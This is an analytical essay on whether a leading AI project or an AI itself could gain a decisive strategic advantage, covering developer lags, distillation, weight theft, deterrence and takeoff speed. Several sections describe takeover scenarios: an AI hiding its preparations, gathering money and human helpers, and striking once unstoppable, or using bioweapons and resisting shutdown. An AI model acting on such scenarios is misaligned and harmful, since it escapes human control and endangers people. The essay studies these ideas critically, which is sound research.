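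A moderate takeoff can produce a very large gap if most of the growth comes at the end. If growth stays exponential or slows, a year-long takeoff with the same lag produces a much smaller gap.

### What shrinks a lag

The arithmetic assumes that both projects follow the same curve, that the lag stays constant, and that nothing passes from the leader to the follower. But ideas, staff, code and trained models all pass between AI projects. This *spillover* limits the lag. If rivals can copy each advance three months after the leader makes it, they will never be much more than three months behind, however long the leader's original head start was.

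Even if the lag in time is limited, the gap in capability widens as progress speeds up. If rivals take three months to copy the leader's advances, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2 when capability doubles every year, 8 when it doubles every month, and more than 8,000 when it doubles every week. Copying fast enough to keep rivals level today would be far too slow in a fast takeoff.

Grace noted that before crossover, most of the improvement in an AI system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project that relies mainly on published ideas and purchased chips cannot easily pull ahead of rivals with access to both.

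Her conclusion does not follow if the project's own staff do most of the work. Bostrom counts their work separately from the rest of the world's, and before crossover the project could be doing most of the work in secret. The Manhattan Project gathered a large share of the world's best physicists in one place. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that the company thinks some of its methods are not common knowledge.

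In a reply that appears in Grace's guide, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world because a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. The group will usually sell or lease its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If the rest of the world is six months behind on the same exponential curve, productivity would have to double about every two weeks to produce that gap. A project a hundred times as large would have to become only 100 times more productive, which would require productivity to double about every four weeks.

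The speed of spillover depends on how it happens. Publication can take months or years, and a researcher who changes companies takes along a good understanding of what worked but still has to rebuild it. Imitating a finished model is often quicker. In *distillation*, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Just Security notes that the technique is well established and often legitimate, and companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

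The US government says that Chinese companies use distillation on a much larger scale, and without permission. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies alleged DeepSeek had drawn on four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and one of Grok, and Moonshot on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

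If the agencies are right, part of the leaders' advantage passes to their rivals soon after each release. But a rival has to wait for access to a model before distilling it, and learns mainly what that model can already do. The rival also needs a reasonably capable model of its own to train.

Followers can catch up using much less computing power than the leader did. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released the previous August. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute as speculative, and the scores don't show how much of the reduction in computing power came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own research.

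A lagging project could catch up overnight by stealing the leader's model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stressed in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a finished model is a large file of numbers, its *weights*. Someone who copied the file would not need to repeat the training or understand how it worked. Aschenbrenner warned that trillions of dollars of American investment would matter little if China could steal the weights or the main algorithmic secrets, and complained that AI companies measured their security against that of ordinary technology start-ups.

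RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Companies would need the highest level to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and reaching it could take five years of research and heavy investment. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, judged that neither Anthropic nor its competitors seemed on track to protect their weights from state-level thieves by 2027. Anthropic says it ultimately plans to reach that standard, but AI Lab Watch found this dubious. Strict security would probably also slow down the leader's own researchers, costing it part of the lead that the security was protecting.

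A thief who steals the leader's model weights matches the leader only on the day of the theft. Running many copies of a frontier model takes a lot of chips, and improving it takes more. If the leader has ten times as many chips as the thief, it will probably start pulling ahead again at once. An early theft therefore helps much less than a late one. In a takeoff where capability doubles every week, a model stolen three months before the end is about 8,000 times less capable than the final one, unless the thief can keep improving it or steal again.

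### What stretches a lag

Spillover may also weaken as the leader gets further ahead. Bostrom compares a follower to a cyclist who rides in the shelter of the one in front and loses that shelter by dropping too far back. A project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to use them. A leader far enough ahead might also be able to sabotage its competitors or stop leaks. If AI does the leader's research, there are fewer employees for rivals to hire or bribe, although a stolen copy of the AI might be a more valuable source than any employee.

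The leader can keep its own advances secret while still using what everyone else publishes. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses this asymmetry to argue that a project could hoard its innovations and lengthen its lead even if takeoff is not fast.

The simplest form of hoarding is not to release a model. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, and its owner can use it to build the next one. But the owner gives up revenue from customers, which it may need to buy chips. Grace doubted that projects would find this a close decision, since one option would usually be clearly better in the circumstances. She noted that the inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to seize power, even though writing could have looked like a good way to speed up progress.

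Releasing a model can also lengthen the lag, because users generate training data. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), companies whose customers use AI agents for their daily work may be able to train directly on those customers' feedback. A developer that gives away its weights does not automatically see how people use them. The same post predicted that Chinese developers of open-weight models would have trouble getting funding as early as late 2026, and that this would affect their models' capabilities three to nine months later.

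More computing power lets a project train larger models, run more experiments and put more AI researchers to work, so it changes the project's growth rate as well as its starting point. If the leader doubles its capability every five months and the follower every six, the ratio between them grows fourfold over five years. A better basic design could have the same effect, but Hanson doubted that such designs are common. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He thought that getting many details right mattered more. Thousands of details, or a larger stock of chips, are harder for rivals to copy than a single brilliant idea, which they can use once they hear of it.

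### The gaps between developers in 2026

The leading companies are close in capability, at least in the models they have released. In a list Epoch AI published in May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of each other on its index.

| Developer | Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
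| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |

The intervals overlap so much that even the order is uncertain. By central score and release date, the lead passed between OpenAI and Google four times from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks after Google released it. Anthropic scored 156.2 eight weeks after Google first passed that level. In early February, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had released models with almost the same score on the same day. These lags of zero to eight weeks are much closer to the one-month lag in human spaceflight than to the four-year lag in the atomic bomb.

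On the exponential curve, capability would have to double every 17 days to turn an eight-week lead into a tenfold gap. On a runaway curve, the leader with the same eight-week lead would not have a tenfold advantage until about six days before the end. If the released models reflect the companies' real positions, the leader would need either an extremely fast takeoff or a way to lengthen its lead.

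Lags are longer for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Their lag is a rough measure of how soon a capability becomes available to everyone, including people the original developer would not have sold it to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's estimates of how far these models trail closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately measured the gap in cyber capabilities.

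| Date | Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The later estimates are mostly higher, but they cover particular skills, so they do not prove that the general gap has widened since May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months for earlier models.

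AISI's range reflects the length of the tasks. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model released in February 2026, but on long tasks it only matched one from November 2025. If the same pattern holds for AI research, which also involves long tasks, general scores could understate how far behind followers are in the work that drives takeoff.

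Less familiar tests can also show a larger gap. FutureSearch cites an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Developers can prepare a model for well-known benchmarks, deliberately or not, so a lag of three or four months on public tests may understate the real gap. Tests can also overstate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky result. If evaluators test more closed models than open ones, closed models have more chances to be lucky.

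### What public rankings leave out

A lag measured in this way is the time since a closed model first reached the level that an open model has now reached. Open developers may need a quite different amount of time to reach the level of today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from June 2026, using the intelligence index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Nobody could tell from the 3.4-month lag how long Z.ai would take to gain another nine points, especially if the leaders' research was speeding up.

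Rankings compare individual models, so they also leave out how many copies each company can run. If two companies have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, those copies can do ten times as much research. Rankings also don't measure how close a company is to crossover, which matters more for its future growth than a few points on an index.

The most important omission is probably the gap between released and internal models. Companies run and test models before releasing them. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), for example, describes OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped internal tests. Epoch AI lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician, but gives it no score. METR saw scores for unreleased models at Anthropic, but its assessment covered no other company. No public measure regularly tracks how far ahead the internal models are or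 how their makers compare.

Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model a month earlier and the other four months earlier. Public rankings show them as level, yet the second company has had three more months to build on that capability. That lead is longer than any lag between the leading companies' released models in early 2026. If both companies hold back their models for the same length of time, public rankings show the correct lag between them but make both appear to have reached the capability later than they did.

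A secret lead can last for years. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academic researchers found the same ideas independently and announced them in 1976 and 1978. To anyone relying on published work, the academics appeared to be ahead until 1997, when the British government revealed its earlier discovery.

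## From a capability gap to control of the world

A project could have the most capable AI in the world, however large its lead, and still be unable to make anyone else obey it. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, its owners would have to turn the AI's abilities into wealth, weapons or political influence before others caught up or stopped them. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank report on rivalry between the United States and China, argues that this would not happen automatically. The AI would have to do particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which CNAS thinks will sometimes prove unworkable.

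Andrew Lohn makes a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He expects better AI to be decisive in some contests and useless or even harmful in others, depending on the opponent's countermeasures and on bottlenecks unrelated to AI. He also thinks the leader's superiority may be too small and brief to be decisive very often.

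It also matters who controls the AI. Katja Grace noted in her 2014 guide that all the copies of an AI could together achieve far more than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies. If the leading company sells its model to every business and government that can pay, the model could do most of the world's work while the balance of power between its users hardly changes.

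### Outproducing the rest of the world

In the same guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive, because that would turn a billion dollars' worth of work into $10 trillion worth a year. This was about an eighth of world output at the time, around $80 trillion, and Christiano called it a modest fraction. A 1,000-fold gain would bring the team to $1 trillion, which he pointed out would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

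The same sum looks very different for a developer that spends $200 billion a year, roughly the 2026 capital budget of the biggest technology companies.

| Annual budget | Gain needed to reach $1 trillion | Gain needed to reach $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| $200 billion | 5 times | 50 times |

A six-month lead becomes a fiftyfold gap if productivity doubles about once a month. The billion-dollar team would need productivity to double more than twice as often.

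This calculation probably overstates the large developer's share of the world economy. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips that last for years, and many of those chips serve customers rather than the company's own ends. Becoming fifty times better at producing something also doesn't bring in fifty times the revenue, because the price falls as the supply grows. The world economy has grown since 2014 to well over $100 trillion, so $10 trillion would now be less than a tenth of it.

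One reader of Grace's guide thought Christiano's threshold of half the world's output was too high, because a project could instead control the right part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and could steal wealth rather than earn it. Christiano replied that this would work only if the project was better at theft than everyone else. AI seemed to him better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought a dominant company was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to plunder the world without serious consequences. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if the world were still so unprepared when human-level AI looked plausible.

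Christiano gave more weight to the possibility that resources might suddenly change in value. If AI research capacity went from a small part of the world's wealth to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. Its assets would have to become about 90,000 times more valuable relative to everyone else's. The change would also have to surprise investors. Otherwise they would bid up the price of chips and researchers in advance, and many of them would end up owning a share. The size of today's AI budgets suggests that investors have already anticipated part of this change, though they may still be underestimating it.

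### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that there is a level of AI capability that defeats everything below it. People who expect the first advanced AI to bring world control often assume such a threshold. The paper imagines AI progress as a series of numbered levels, where an AI at level 30 might overwhelm rivals at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. If so, reaching any given level first matters little, and the leader has to get many levels ahead. A rival six months behind would trail by fifteen levels only if the leader gained a new level every twelve days or so.

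In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a lead of twenty to thirty years in military technology can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but had better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while killing an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis and destroying more than 3,000 of their tanks.

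Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI researchers might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two to three years in AI amounts to twenty to thirty years of military technology, but a six-month lead amounts to only five years. To get 25 years of progress out of a six-month lead, military research would have to run fifty times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because that could be the gap between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones.

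The comparison leaves out how long weapons take to build. The coalition's weapons had been built over many years and were already in the Gulf when the ground war began. A project with a six-month lead would at first have only better designs. Work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, suggests that armies are slow to turn such advances into military dominance. This work is cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also argue that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and that robotics is progressing too slowly to produce them quickly. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robot factories until the leader can win by quantity alone. But he puts the resulting economic growth in the tens of per cent a year. At that rate, an overwhelming arsenal would take years to build, and everyone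 else would see it happening.

The Gulf War also shows how far a military victory can fall short of political control. The coalition achieved its goal of freeing Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States fought for years to impose a political settlement and failed, despite an enormous technological advantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace used those two wars to make this point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025. Complete world domination, which is part of Bostrom's definition, would mean imposing a political settlement everywhere.

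Bostrom's own path to power depends less on factories and armies. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, he lists six abilities that would matter to an AI seeking control:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategic planning
- persuading and manipulating people
- hacking
- technological research
- economically productive work

An AI that was good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five capabilities. It could then prepare in secret by earning or stealing money, renting computers and recruiting human helpers, so rivals would have no arms build-up to watch. It could reveal itself only when nobody could stop it.

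Bostrom adds that the AI would not choose a plan if present-day people could see why it would fail. That is reasonable, but it makes his scenario hard to argue with, since he can answer any obstacle by supposing that the AI has thought of a way round it. Some obstacles may be impossible to get round, at least in the time available, since even a very intelligent planner cannot build a chip factory in a week.

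### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state can threaten to destroy its attacker's cities even if it is years behind in AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, therefore set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The AI must raise the leader's military capability extremely rapidly or in a single jump, because rivals could keep up with a gradual rise. It must also stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* calls overcoming mutual assured destruction "a high bar", but suggests several ways a state with superintelligence might do it.

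The threat of retaliation deters an attack as long as a state's weapons can survive it and its leaders can still order their use. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all the weapons at once, cut the leaders off from their forces, or intercept nearly every missile. Better AI could help with each of these, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would probably be enough. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez that they expected near-certain success to remain extremely difficult. Defenders can hide their weapons, move them and build decoys, and many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology. The attacker also cannot test its plan on the real target. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed one submarine could still be disastrous for the attacker.

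Suppose an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of twenty targets. The chance of destroying all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each target, it is only about 82 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one breakthrough might expose every target and one countermeasure might protect them all. A leader deciding whether to attack would not know which applied. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake everything on an AI's assurance that it had found all of another country's weapons.

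Deterrence also limits what a stronger country can achieve short of war. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the matters Russia's leaders care about most. A lead in AI that only made the American economy larger would not remove that limit.

These arguments are weaker if takeoff is fast. States have kept their deterrents safe by responding to one another's advances, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that this has worked only because military technology has always moved slowly enough to give them time. If the United States had acquired working intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could open similar windows of vulnerability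 if it progressed faster than states could adapt. He thinks these would be most dangerous if the advance was invisible. Other countries would notice a vast new missile defence system, but they might never learn that a rival had become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected.

Even so, he expects armed forces to need time to test new systems, change their procedures and rehearse an operation that leaves no room for error. That delay protects other countries from a general staff that has just gained a superintelligent adviser, but it would protect them less if the AI did the testing and planning itself.

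### Rivals who respond early

Some of a project's rivals will respond long before it has an overwhelming lead, and its own government may be the first. Bostrom expects a state to nationalise any project on its territory that seems close to takeoff, and to steal or destroy foreign ones if it can. Scientists and engineers built the atomic bomb, but the US government decided what to do with it. A company months ahead of every competitor could therefore lose its project to the state. Bostrom also warns that governments might not notice in time or might not believe what they are told. President Roosevelt remained sceptical about the bomb even when the Manhattan Project was running at full scale.

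Weaker rivals could also combine against the leader. Christiano expected wartime allies to share a new technology until at most a handful of factions were left. Kokotajlo (2019) argued against a version of this view, in which a leader always has slightly weaker competitors that will unite against it. Whether an alliance is strong enough depends on the size of the leader's advantage. Four equal rivals can together outweigh a leader three times as strong as each of them, but not one a thousand times as strong.

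They would also have to trust one another, and the leader might try to divide them by offering to share what it had. At Reykjavík in 1986, Ronald Reagan proposed sharing American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse. In Bostrom's account, he could not believe the Americans would share their most advanced military research when they would not even share their milking technology.

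A leader can also build a coalition of its own. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one reader gave the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of a decisive advantage, because a few hundred men had twice defeated millions. Others objected that the Spanish had help from epidemics and from many local rebels, who wrongly expected to do well under the new rulers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find such allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI, and it would become clear only afterwards that the AI was in charge. If he is right, the leader needs much less strength of its own than Christiano's productivity figures suggest.

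Rivals that cannot catch up might attack instead. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence will bring military dominance should expect other states to think so too, and to see a project to build it as a threat to their survival. Such a state might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than permanent subordination. Katzke and Futerman think the leader can escape this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can still win the race. They think a project that large probably can't be kept secret.

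Even when a project is impossible to hide, its progress can remain secret. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive particles, but some senior officials still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. A breakthrough in AI would probably leave no such trace. Rivals could count a company's data centres from space without knowing that the software inside had improved a hundredfold within months. They might then attack too late, or attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

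Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to ask whether a state should race. Each number in the table is the value of an outcome to the state, and only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4, reduced to 3 | 2, reduced to 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a two-sided race because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still better if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that a state can make its rival less likely to race by holding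 back and by using diplomacy or deterrence. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that a well-informed state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, because winning such a race is so dangerous.

Part of that danger is that the winner may lose control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would give any state a decisive strategic advantage, since the state would have to keep control of its own systems. This is a good argument against racing, but it weakens Bostrom's prediction much less. He thinks the power lies first of all in the AI itself, which might turn on everyone, including its makers. The world would then still have a single ruler, the AI.

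### From advantage to singleton

Bostrom's example of an unused advantage is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that tried to develop a bomb. Bertrand Russell, otherwise known for opposing wars, and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for a first strike or the threat of one.

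The United States tried a milder approach in 1946. Under the Baruch plan, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly to a United Nations agency that controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. No permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted. If he had accepted it, the agreement would have created something close to a singleton in nuclear matters.

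Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation in this position might hold back. One is that people benefit less from each additional resource, so they avoid gambles in which they could lose what they have. He observes that a state will not typically risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. That bet breaks even on average. But if a state values territory in proportion to its square root, ten times the territory is worth only about 3.2 times as much, so the state would want at least a 32 per cent chance of winning. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would accept any chance above 10 per cent.

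People also follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefit, and they know that revolutions seldom turn out as planned. An AI might have no such rules, and a superintelligent one might predict the consequences well enough that the risk would deter it less.

Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of those 60 can do the same to the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 can do it to the other 15. Everyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules. Bostrom thinks an AI that was a single unified agent would not face this problem.

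The last restraint is the harm that conquest would do. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have killed a vast number of people, and Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that American leaders did not think their public would tolerate a first strike. With a large enough technological lead, conquest could do almost no harm. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade most of their people to give up their weapons. He is not sure there would be a convincing moral objection if the country used its power to set up a fair and representative world government.

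Bostrom concludes that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than the United States was. His argument about cost is the most secure, because it applies whoever is in charge. His other arguments depend on what the AI is like. An AI successfully trained to respect fixed prohibitions, or to want only a limited amount of anything, would share some of the restraints that humans have. Thousands of copies of an AI with different instructions might not behave as a single agent.

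An obedient AI, on the other hand, could free its owners from depending on other people's cooperation. A ruler today needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or join a coup. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with AI-controlled forces would no longer face that risk. Katzke and Futerman fear that even a democracy's own superintelligence project would concentrate too much power for its checks and balances to survive. A president with a superintelligence that followed every order might need almost no one's cooperation to conquer the world, whereas Truman would have needed that of a very large number of Americans.

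## Whether one project can win without a fast takeoff

Bostrom expected that in a slow takeoff several projects would advance together, with none far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Since 2016, several writers have looked for ways one project might win anyway. For example, an AI might need superiority in only one kind of attack, or a company might keep its discoveries secret for a few crucial years.

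### An edge in one kind of attack

Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), argued that a fast takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage but is not necessary. An AI vastly better than humans at everything could overpower them, but so could an AI with a single offensive ability that beat humanity's defences, if it was competent enough to keep itself running afterwards. In Sotala's example, an AI that is outstanding at biological warfare but only moderately good at logistics and production devastates society with plagues. It then takes over abandoned buildings and machines, and expands using drone factories that it bought legally.

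Sotala relies on two points from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do, and a defender has to stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If attack is that much easier, a small lead in one crucial skill could be enough, even if a self-improving AI soon runs into diminishing returns. Schneier also observed that society has mostly won so far because attackers could not do enough damage to bring it down, but he was unsure whether that would last.

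How capable the AI has to be depends partly on its goals. An AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi might destroy civilisation to remove a possible threat. One that wants the people now alive to be happy would need a gentler method, which probably takes more skill. Either would need electricity and spare parts, so an AI that depends on human-run power stations has a strong reason not to wreck the economy. It might take the risk anyway if it expected people to shut it down. Vadim Kosoy commented on the post that automation would gradually free AI from this dependence. A slow takeoff leaves more time for that to happen.

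It also leaves time for the defenders to get their own AI. Sotala imagines one AI against humanity, but if several projects have comparable systems, some of those systems could detect outbreaks and design vaccines. If a small edge is enough to ruin the world, several AIs could have that power at the same time without any of them being able to rule the others.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, introduced a weaker concept that fits this situation better, a *major strategic advantage*, which means enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI with this advantage might attack even with no hope of ruling the world, perhaps to gain some independence or to stop a more powerful AI from taking over, and the attack could still kill hundreds of millions of people. So a world of several comparable AIs could be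 very dangerous even if none of them can win.

AI could also gain control without attacking anyone. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists a gradual handover as one of four routes to a decisive advantage. As AI makes up more of the economy, people have stronger incentives to develop it further and give it more control. Power could pass this way to AI systems collectively, without any one project beating the others. Sotala notes that an AI that had gradually gained a lot of power might later find a way to gain much more.

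### Thirty years of progress in three

In a 2019 article for AI Impacts about a single project pulling ahead of its competitors, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even on that forecast, he thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to take over the world.

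Several times in the past 300 years, he claimed, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. To compare countries across time, he borrowed the Elo scale from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. But no state ever got thirty years ahead of all the others, and the few most advanced ones kept each other in check.

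Thirty years of progress takes three years at 10 times the usual pace and about four months at 100 times. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead in that range should be enough for world domination, and such leads are fairly common.

The leader would then have to keep its lead for a few years, using everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions that would change less. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought the leader could manage without selling its discoveries. DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company, so he saw no reason why a project could not run on its backers' money for about five years.

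Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country. But it was trying to keep the secrets of an entire economy for decades, whereas an AI company would only have to keep its own secrets for a few years.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" as innovation speeds up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar possibility where AI improves quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly through the economy, so outsiders see little of the progress until someone deploys it. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader starts a year ahead but leaks cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the Industrial Revolution's pace, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years, so he seems to assume that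 research has sped up further by then.

The comparison with past states is shaky. Germany's tanks would soon have run out of fuel in the Europe of 1910, and a company thirty years ahead of its time is much weaker than a country with the same lead. Funding a silent project would also be much harder now. The biggest technology companies each plan to invest about $200 billion in 2026, and DeepMind's annual loss was about half a per cent of that.

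The assumption about leaks looks weaker too. Kokotajlo was thinking mainly of leaked ideas, which a rival has to understand and put to use, rather than stolen model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no leader is likely to gain a huge advantage if companies cannot prevent theft by rivals that have the skill and chips to use a stolen model.

Kokotajlo also considered whether rivals could unite and withhold their technology from the leader. He thought this would be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. If the rivals succeeded, he added, their coalition would itself be another project and could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

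### The mistake in the argument

Within a few months, Kokotajlo realised that the argument had a serious flaw, which he said none of the critical commenters on the article had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, by the number of secret ideas the leader has and by the time its rival needs to catch up. When everyone makes discoveries faster, a rival needs less time to catch up on the same number of secrets.

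He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every project relies entirely on its own secret research. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The leader still gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds becomes much smaller.

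Suppose public research produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else knows. The leader is three years ahead, because a rival relying on public research would need three years to learn as many. If public research becomes ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs 3,000 secret ideas, which would have been a thirty-year lead at the old pace.

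How long the leader takes to build up those 3,000 secrets depends on how much of its progress comes from its own research. The table assumes that nothing leaks and that the rival has no secrets of its own.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself | Time needed if public research is 10 times as fast | Time needed if it is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 years | 2.4 years |
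| 30% | 6 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3 years | 3 months |

A company responsible for a tenth of the progress would need either an enormous acceleration or decades without a leak. Kokotajlo thought a single corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive strategic advantage. In this simple model, that corporation would need six years without a leak if research were ten times as fast, so his conclusion probably requires even faster research.

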